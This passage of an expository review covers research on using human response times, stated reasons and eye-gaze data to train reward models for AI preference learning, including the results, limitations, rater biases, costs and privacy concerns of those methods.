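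The improvement is consistent but small, and there were only two weights to estimate, one for money and one for delay. The target also came from choices alone, which identify only the product of drift and boundary, so the test cannot show whether these people were equally cautious.

### Adapting a reward model to a new person

An average may not suit any one person. Sun, Xu and Wei instead try to adapt a reward model to each new kind of person (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026). They use a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. It takes a few of the person's comparisons as part of its input and predicts the next one without further training.

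A simplified transformer with one layer provably cannot learn everyone's preferences correctly from choices alone, however many examples it is given. The layer summarises the examples by averaging the choices, and the average choice levels off near +1 or −1 as preferences get stronger. A fixed linear correction that suits people with mild preferences will therefore be wrong for people with strong ones. The ratio of average choice to average response time does not level off, so the same layer can use it for everyone.

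Sun and colleagues describe the failure as a limit of choice data even for expressive transformers, but their theorem covers only the simplified one. Someone could recover the relative weights of a new person from enough choices with an ordinary logistic regression. Their experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, suggest that larger networks also struggle in practice:

| Data | Accuracy with choices only | Accuracy with choices and times |
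|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters of a familiar kind | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated raters of a new kind | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar people | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, new people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food data come from 42 people who chose between two pairs of foods, knowing they would receive a random food from the pair they chose. The figures are for 16 examples per prediction. With four examples, including response times raised accuracy for new people from 58.1% to 60.5%.

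These are real response times, and they helped. But the method averages choices and times over several raters of the same kind, then divides one average by the other. A company would have to know which raters are of the same kind and have them all answer the same questions.

### Ranking times within one rater

Kaufmann and colleagues assume much less about response times. They assume only that when the same rater answers two similar questions, the quicker answer usually reflects the stronger preference. They do not use the drift-diffusion model or compare one person's times with another's.

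ResponseRank sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster comparisons. Suppose a rater answers one question in two seconds and another in five. A reward model could put the preferred answer ahead by 1.5 in the quick comparison and 0.5 in the slow one, or the reverse. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases, but ResponseRank favors the first.

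ResponseRank adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the end of the list and calculates how probable the full order is. At each step, the chance that a comparison comes next is e^gap divided by the sum of e^gap over everything not yet placed. For the first version this gives

e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.39

and for the second version it gives 0.19, so training favours the first. The imaginary comparison ensures that the preferred answers still score higher than the others. If a list contains only one real comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so companies can mix data with and without times.

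Kaufmann and colleagues first tried this on small sets of simulated comparisons, with some groups of raters much faster than others. ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full set. The gain was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the times, because those times were the noisiest. In that case, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices, compared with 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times. A method that used the times but ignored differences in speed between raters did worse than both, at 71.4%.

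Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a data set in which 227 people compared answers from language models. Four people judged each pair, and the data set includes the time they spent. The researchers trained reward models on one judgement per pair and tested them on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark.

| What determined the order of the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
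| Response times | 47.2 |
| Chance | 47.7 |
| The rater's statement that the preference was clear or slight | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Using real response times worked no better than using a random order, and both did about five points worse than ignoring the order. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, response times beat Bradley–Terry by 72.4% to 70.9%. But a random order scored 72.2%, so the gain probably came from how ResponseRank trains the model rather than from the response times.

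Agreement added 3.0 points, which suggests that the method works when it has a good measure of strength. Using agreement, the reward model also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final Bradley–Terry score. But a company has to collect four judgements per pair to measure agreement, so this doesn't reduce human effort.

Kaufmann and colleagues think the response times may have failed because MultiPref's raters had to do more than choose an answer. They also had to say how strong their preference was, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justify their judgements. The recorded time covers all of this, so it could be long even for a rater who had a strong preference and chose at once, if they then spent a minute explaining why.

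Text length is another likely reason. For a typical rater, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length, but only at −0.08 with agreement among raters. Comparing times only between texts of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05. The weak link between response time and agreement was therefore partly due to people agreeing slightly less about longer texts.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that simpler tasks might give better results. Reading two long answers takes far longer than choosing between snacks or gambles, and deciding may take only a small part of that time. Companies could record when a rater finishes reading, or ask for the choice before asking for anything else. Until someone tests this, the case for using response times to train language models rests mostly on simulations and laboratory choices.

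### Fast because sure, or fast because bored

All these methods use response time to measure how strong a preference is, and they treat choices as noisy but undistorted evidence of what the rater wants. Using response time to correct a distortion can require treating a fast response as weaker evidence of what the rater wants, rather than as a sign of a strong preference.

*Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (Wang and Zaman, 2016) studied people who choose without caring. Wang and Zaman asked 42 students supervised by a researcher and 164 unsupervised online workers to compare items such as films and mathematicians. The workers took an average of 2.11 seconds to choose, and the students took 3.18. On average, the workers chose the less popular item in a pair 30% of the time, and the students chose it 21% of the time. The workers' response times also depended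 less on how close the choice was.

Wang and Zaman conclude that the workers were less engaged, and their model gives each person a disengagement parameter ε. If w is an item's share of the two utilities, the chance of choosing it is

(w + ε) / (1 + 2ε)

An engaged person with ε = 0 chooses an item with w = 0.8 in 80% of cases. With ε = 0.5 this falls to 65%, and with ε = 2 to 56%. A larger ε also makes responses faster and less dependent on the items. If someone's response times suggest that ε is 0.5, an analyst can recover the 80% from the observed 65% instead of concluding that the person's preference is weak.

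A variant of the model covers people who say yes to everything, as some users of the dating app Tinder do to get more matches. Here ε raises the chance of "yes" instead of pulling it toward 50%. With w = 0.3 and ε = 1, the person says yes 65% of the time. This leaning toward one response is much like a response bias.

However, the experiment does not establish that the workers were careless, because they may instead have disagreed more with one another. Everyone in the data had correctly answered test questions about which number was larger and had matched every item to its name. In the two-group example above, choices split fairly evenly and many answers are fast, although everyone follows their own preference. Researchers would have to ask the same person the same question again to tell disagreement from carelessness, because someone with a strong preference would repeat the answer and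 someone choosing at random often would not.

Echenique and colleagues' method gives a careless answer at time 0.1 a weight of 9. Random answers cancel out on average, but they make the estimate much noisier. They also lower the estimated boundary, which reduces the weight of everyone who took their time. ResponseRank is better protected, because a rater who rushes through everything gets no extra weight. But if a rater gets bored halfway through and starts rushing, ResponseRank would treat the careless half as the strongest preferences.

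A response bias causes larger errors, and adding response times makes them worse. The indifferent people described earlier have a starting point of 0.4, which leads them to choose A 70% of the time. An analyst using choices alone, with the boundary correctly set to 1, would infer a drift of 0.42 toward A. With the weights in the table above, the estimate would be about 2, because most of the quick responses are for A. If the analyst also estimated the boundary from these data, it would come out at 0.6, the distance from the starting point to A, and the estimated drift would be about 0.8.

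Companies can prevent part of this by randomising which answer comes first. If answer A comes before answer B in half of their comparisons, a leaning toward the first answer favours each equally often and cancels out among indifferent raters. Randomising cannot remove a bias toward long answers, because an answer is equally long in either position. If raters favour long answers because they look thorough, the bias appears in the drift, and response times cannot separate it from a real liking for detail.

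None of the methods described here uses response times to separate order or length bias from preference. Kaufmann and colleagues group comparisons by length to make the times comparable, which leaves any bias toward long answers in the choices. A test for order bias would be fairly simple. As with defaults, an advantage for the first answer would suggest a response bias if it fades among slower responses and a valuation bias if it persists. A very quick choice of the first answer might also mean that the rater never read the second, but only a record of scrolling or gaze could show this.

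### If raters learn that their speed counts

Response times are informative partly because people have no reason to manipulate them. Raters would have a reason if they learned that fast answers carry more weight. In the two-group example, the majority could change the estimate from B to A by answering about 30% faster, without changing any of their choices. The minority could speed up in response, and the times would then reflect how eager raters were to win.

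ResponseRank would be harder to exploit because it ranks each rater's response times only against that rater's other times, so nobody can make all their preferences look strong at once. But a rater who wanted to influence answers about politics, for example, could still go quickly through those questions and slowly through the rest.

If a company instead used response times to detect careless raters, raters would have an incentive to answer slowly. Those who expected the company to discard fast answers could choose at once and wait before clicking, so their times would be poor measures of both engagement and strength of preference. Paying per comparison already gives raters a reason to hurry, whatever the company does with the times.

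Hurrying could also change raters' choices. Raters who decide on less evidence choose more randomly, and time pressure can change what people look at first, as it did in the experiment on sharing money. A company could measure these effects by telling a random half of its raters how it uses their response times, then comparing the two groups' speed and choices.

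## Stated reasons and gaze in AI preference learning

A response time may show that a rater strongly preferred one option, but not what the rater liked about it. Suppose a company is training a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for storing toys. In every comparison, the arm handles a large red box in one clip and a small blue box in the other, and the rater always prefers the first clip. A reward model could fit these comparisons perfectly by scoring boxes on either size or colour. If it scores them on colour, it will favour the wrong box when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one.

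More comparisons of the same kind would not identify the preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* to argue for collecting a stated reason with each choice, such as "because the box is larger".

The company could also just show the rater a large blue box next to a small red one, which works if somebody has noticed that size and colour always go together. But two answers from a language model differ in length, tone, detail and much else at once, and nobody can list all these differences in advance and vary them separately. A rater who gives a reason identifies the difference that mattered, or at least one that seemed to matter.

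### Splitting a reward by the stated reason

Hwang and colleagues call their method ReCouPLe. The rater compares two *trajectories*, which are records of what the robot observed and did, and the reward model scores them in these steps:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns each trajectory into a vector φ, which is a list of numbers.
2. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ.
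3. The reward is φ · θ, which means multiplying the matching entries of φ and θ and adding up the results.
4. The method splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason, (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) × ψ, and a remainder at right angles to it.
5. Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way.

For example, suppose the vectors have two entries, with ψ = (1, 0) for "larger" and θ = (1, 1). The encoder initially maps the large red box to (2, 3) and the small blue box to (1, 0), so the first entry follows size and the second follows redness. The rewards are 5 and 1, which is the right order. But the part aligned with the reason accounts for only 1 of the 4 points between them, and redness accounts for the other 3. If the boxes swapped colours, the large one would get a reward of 2 and the small one 4.

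Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce three losses. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the aligned part alone, so that it has to explain the choice. The second is the squared difference between the two remainders, here 3² = 9. The third penalizes an aligned part that exceeds a set share of the total reward, because otherwise the encoder could make the remainders equal by reducing both to zero. If training moved the boxes to (4, 5) and (1, 5), the remainders would be equal and the whole difference in reward would come from the stated reason.

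None of these losses specifies what "larger" looks like. If the larger box were red in all the training data, the encoder could satisfy all three losses by making the first entry track redness instead of size. ReCouPLe therefore requires training data in which the same reason appears in situations where the misleading cue differs. In the main test, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. The reason was "the cube is larger" in both tasks, so redness alone could not explain the preferences in both.

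The researchers trained the reward model on 1,000 comparisons per task and then swapped the colours. The table shows the share of new comparisons in which the model scored the correct trajectory higher.

| Training data | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, a reason for every pair | 82% | 94% |
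| Both tasks, a reason for a quarter of pairs | 78% | 94% |

The increase from 54% to 82% in the picking task reflects both the reasons and the addition of a second task. Reasons alone account for the increase from 60% to 82%. The method also depends on its strict requirement that the remainders be equal. A looser variant, which only encourages the aligned gap to exceed the gap in the remainders, reached 63% on picking.

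With four tasks, reasons made almost no difference on average when the reward model received a list of each cube's size, colour and position. It was correct 87.8% of the time with reasons and 86.4% without. When it received camera images instead, the averages were 98.5% with reasons and 70.5% without. Colour is probably easier than size to detect in an image, which would make the model more likely to rely on the misleading cue.

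The experimenters supplied these reasons themselves instead of collecting them from people. They defined the better trajectory as the one with the larger cube and attached the reason "the cube is larger" to it. In another set of robot tasks, a program chose each reason from the components of the true reward, favouring those that contributed most to the difference in reward, and accuracy on a task not in the training data rose from 55% to 66%. These experiments measure how much truthful reasons help, but not whether people give them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain.

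Suppose a rater picks the red box because red catches the eye, but says that size was the reason. ReCouPLe corrects a distortion if the rater wants a large box, but removes a real preference if the rater wanted a red box and mentioned size because it sounded more sensible. The training data are identical in both cases, so the correction depends on how accurate the rater's account is, and people often misreport what influenced them.

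### Reasons from people

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot driving around obstacles. For each of 350 pairs, a person chose a clip and ticked reasons for the choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

Their neural network predicts the choice and the ticked reasons from a shared layer. This is a weaker use of reasons than in ReCouPLe, because the network could predict "safe clearance" correctly and still base the reward on something else. The researchers also tried penalizing rewards that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next, which requires nothing extra from people.

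They then trained the robot on a mixture of an ordinary task reward and the learned human reward, giving the human reward a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The last column shows how often three judges, who didn't know which training had produced each path, preferred the robot's path in paired comparisons.

| What the human reward was trained with | Reached the goal, weight 0.1 | Reached the goal, weight 0.2 | Preferred by judges, weight 0.2 |
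|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped compared with choices alone, but the penalty helped more. So it's unclear how much of the benefit came from what people said, since predicting a second set of labels may have just made training more stable. Shuffling the reasons among the comparisons would help check this, much as Kaufmann and colleagues compared real response times with randomly ordered ones. The experiment also had no misleading cue like the colour of the box, so it doesn't show whether people's reasons would solve the problem such cues cause.

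In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also draw conclusions from what raters leave out. Their raters compare mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, weight and smell, and describe which features mattered. The method treats any feature the rater doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms, keeps the rater's verdict, and adds the result to the training data. A rater who mentions only one feature can thus produce up to 31 extra comparisons, one for each way of swapping some or all of the other five.

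This is efficient, but it relies on what raters leave unsaid, which is the least reliable part of a verbal report. Suppose mushroom A is better than B by 3 points on colour and by 2 points each on weight and smell. A rater who says "the colour" has truthfully given the main reason. If the mushrooms' weights and smells are swapped, A is still better by 3 points on colour but worse by 4 on the other two combined, so the rater would now choose B, but the method would still record a preference for A.

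In a study with 36 people, Peng and colleagues found that descriptions and feature-by-feature judgements led to more accurate reward models than plain comparisons. The advantage was largest when few features mattered. The researchers trained participants to judge mushrooms by a given scoring rule rather than by their own tastes, so the right reason was again known in advance, although participants could misstate it.

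The study also measured effort. People who judged each feature separately took longer than those who made plain comparisons, but people who also wrote a description did not take detectably longer, which is odd because they had more to do. With 12 people per group, this is weak evidence that writing descriptions takes little effort.

### Reasons from a language model

A company could have a language model write the reasons instead of asking raters for them. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a request, two answers and the verdict, and asked it to explain the verdict. They then trained a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the explanation.

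On one data set, the model trained without explanations needed about 9,000 comparisons to beat its starting version 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, while the model trained with explanations needed 3,000. The content of the explanations also mattered. A model trained on explanations shuffled among the comparisons won less than 1% of contests against one trained on the originals, and a model trained on explanations with the opposite meaning won 10%.

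So the model being trained does learn something from the explanations, but it comes from the language model that wrote them. That language model has information about which answer won and what people usually value in answers, but not about why this rater chose as they did. If someone picked the first answer because it came first and never read the other, the language model would still explain the choice by the first answer's merits, and the training data would contain an order effect labelled as a judgement of quality.

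The writer of the explanations can have a large influence on the trained model, including on the length of its answers. In UltraFeedback, one of the data sets that Just and colleagues used, the preferred answers average 1,305 characters and the others 1,124. Whoever rated them may have wanted length, or the longer answers may have been better in other ways. Training on the comparisons alone produced a model whose answers were about 60% longer than those of the model trained with explanations. The researchers observe that answers become much shorter when the explanations mention conciseness. The shorter answers may be an improvement, but they partly reflect a language model's explanation of why the longer answers won.

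### Gaze predicted from the text

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar shortcut with gaze. Its method, GazeReward, adds predicted eye movements to a reward model instead of recorded ones. A separate model, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, predicts how long a reader would look at each word. A small network turns these predictions into vectors, which the reward model receives together with the text. The reward model then learns from human comparisons in the usual way.

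Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. They did this because readers take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, about 14 or 15 letters to the right but only 3 or 4 to the left. Training determines how far to spread the time in each direction.

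Both teams tested reward models built on Llama 3 8B, an open language model from 2024. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Data set | Text only | Predicted gaze, best version | Predicted gaze, repeated by Lee and colleagues | Predicted gaze spread over neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 65.5% | 71.5% | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 53.3% | 62.4% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
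| UltraFeedback | not tested | not tested | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Lee and colleagues compared their refinement with the earlier gaze method, not with text alone, so the last two columns show only what the spreading added. The spreading's resemblance to human reading explains little of the gain, since spreading the times equally far in both directions gave 74.2% on OASST1, almost as much as the 74.8% with separate distances. On HelpSteer2, training spread the times further to the left than to the right. The refinement also made results on OASST1 vary much less between training runs, which suggests that part of the benefit came from smoothing out noisy predictions.

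These gains may seem to show that gaze reveals something about raters that their choices do not. But predicted gaze is calculated from the text, which the reward model already has. If x is the text and g(x) the predicted gaze, then

P(rater prefers A, given x and g(x)) = P(rater prefers A, given x)

With unlimited comparisons, a flexible enough reward model could do equally well without the gaze predictions. The predictions can help in practice because the training sets are small, with about 6,600 comparisons in OASST1, and because the predictor adds information about how other people read. This information may help the reward model find useful features of the text with less data.

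Predicted gaze cannot reveal an individual rater's distortion, because two raters who choose differently between the same answers get the same predicted gaze, even if one read carefully and the other barely looked. GazeReward also processes each answer separately, so its prediction does not depend on which answer came first on the screen. A predictor that took layout into account could learn how it affects readers in general, but not what a particular rater did.

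### What recorded gaze could add

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the first one 60% of the time. Perhaps 20% of raters never read the second answer and always choose the first, while the rest split evenly (20 + 40 = 60%). Or perhaps everyone reads both and leans slightly toward the first. Recorded gaze could distinguish these explanations, because 20% of raters would never look at the second answer under the first explanation. Predicted gaze would be the same under both.

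In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people who each judged 30 pairs of language model answers from OASST1. Participants read and rated each answer in turn, then chose between the two.

The researchers compared the recordings with the output of a gaze predictor also used in GazeReward. Both showed more time per word on rejected answers. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more looking at rejected answers. The last two columns cover a subset of 214 answers that three readers annotated unanimously.

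| Measure per word | Recorded, all answers | Predicted, all answers | Recorded, subset | Predicted, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Length of first look | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Number of looks | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

All the recorded differences are statistically clear, but among the predicted ones, only the differences in total reading time and in the length of the first look across all answers are clear. So the predictor missed much of the difference in how often people returned to a word, though it did at least as well on first looks across all answers.

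Even the recorded differences are small. If they follow a bell curve, people spent longer per word on the rejected answer in about 58% of pairs, so guessing that they prefer the answer they read faster would be only slightly better than chance. The direction is also the opposite of that in experiments with snacks, in which people looked longer at what they chose. People may look longer at a word just because it is difficult.

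These results are less informative about individual readers than they seem. Other people had supplied the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in the original data set. The 24 readers agreed with those labels only 58% of the time, so in many pairs the reader had chosen the "rejected" answer. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also averaged the measurements when several people had read the same answer, which makes the signal steadier but removes the individual differences that would reveal a distortion. They released the separate recordings, so someone could repeat the analysis with each reader's own choices.

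Anyone using such recordings to find unread answers should analyze whole passages instead of single words. The readers' eyes landed on only about half of the words, but they may still have read the rest. The tracker also sometimes placed a look on the wrong line, which the researchers had to correct for. These problems matter much less for judging whether someone looked at the second answer at all.

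### Cost and privacy

Recording gaze is expensive at the scale of AI training. OASST-ETC excluded two of its first 26 participants because of poor data, even though it was run in a laboratory and participants looked at a cross before each answer to correct any misalignment. UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 comparisons, so recording just one reader for each would take more than 2,100 sessions of 30 pairs. Webcams would be cheaper and would let raters work remotely, but they would film them in their homes. They are also less precise, so they would be better suited to checking whether a rater read an answer than to analysing gaze word by word.

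The main drawback of asking for reasons is the extra time raters need. If giving a reason doubles the time per comparison, asking for one in a quarter of comparisons adds 25% to the total. In the picking task, asking that often gave most of the benefit. Hwang and colleagues suggest going further and asking only when a reason is likely to be informative, for example when two features have always appeared together. Ticking reasons on a list is quicker than writing free text, but raters can't use the list to give a reason that the company did not think of.

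Asking raters for reasons may also change their choices. If the company asks about randomly selected comparisons, and only after the rater has chosen, it can check whether choices change as raters come to expect the question.

Stated reasons and gaze carry different privacy risks because people control what they say better than where they look. A rater explaining why a medical answer was helpful might mention their own illness, but they can choose to leave it out. Their eye movements may reveal an interest they would not have disclosed. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues point out that GazeReward avoids this problem by using predicted gaze, but this works only because predicted gaze contains no information about the rater.

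The OASST-ETC researchers obtained written consent and published records that nobody can link to a participant. To correct for a rater's habits, a company would have to link that person's records over time, at least under a pseudonym, which makes the person easier to identify. If the company only needs to know whether raters read both answers, it could process the video on the rater's own computer and store only a yes or no for each comparison.
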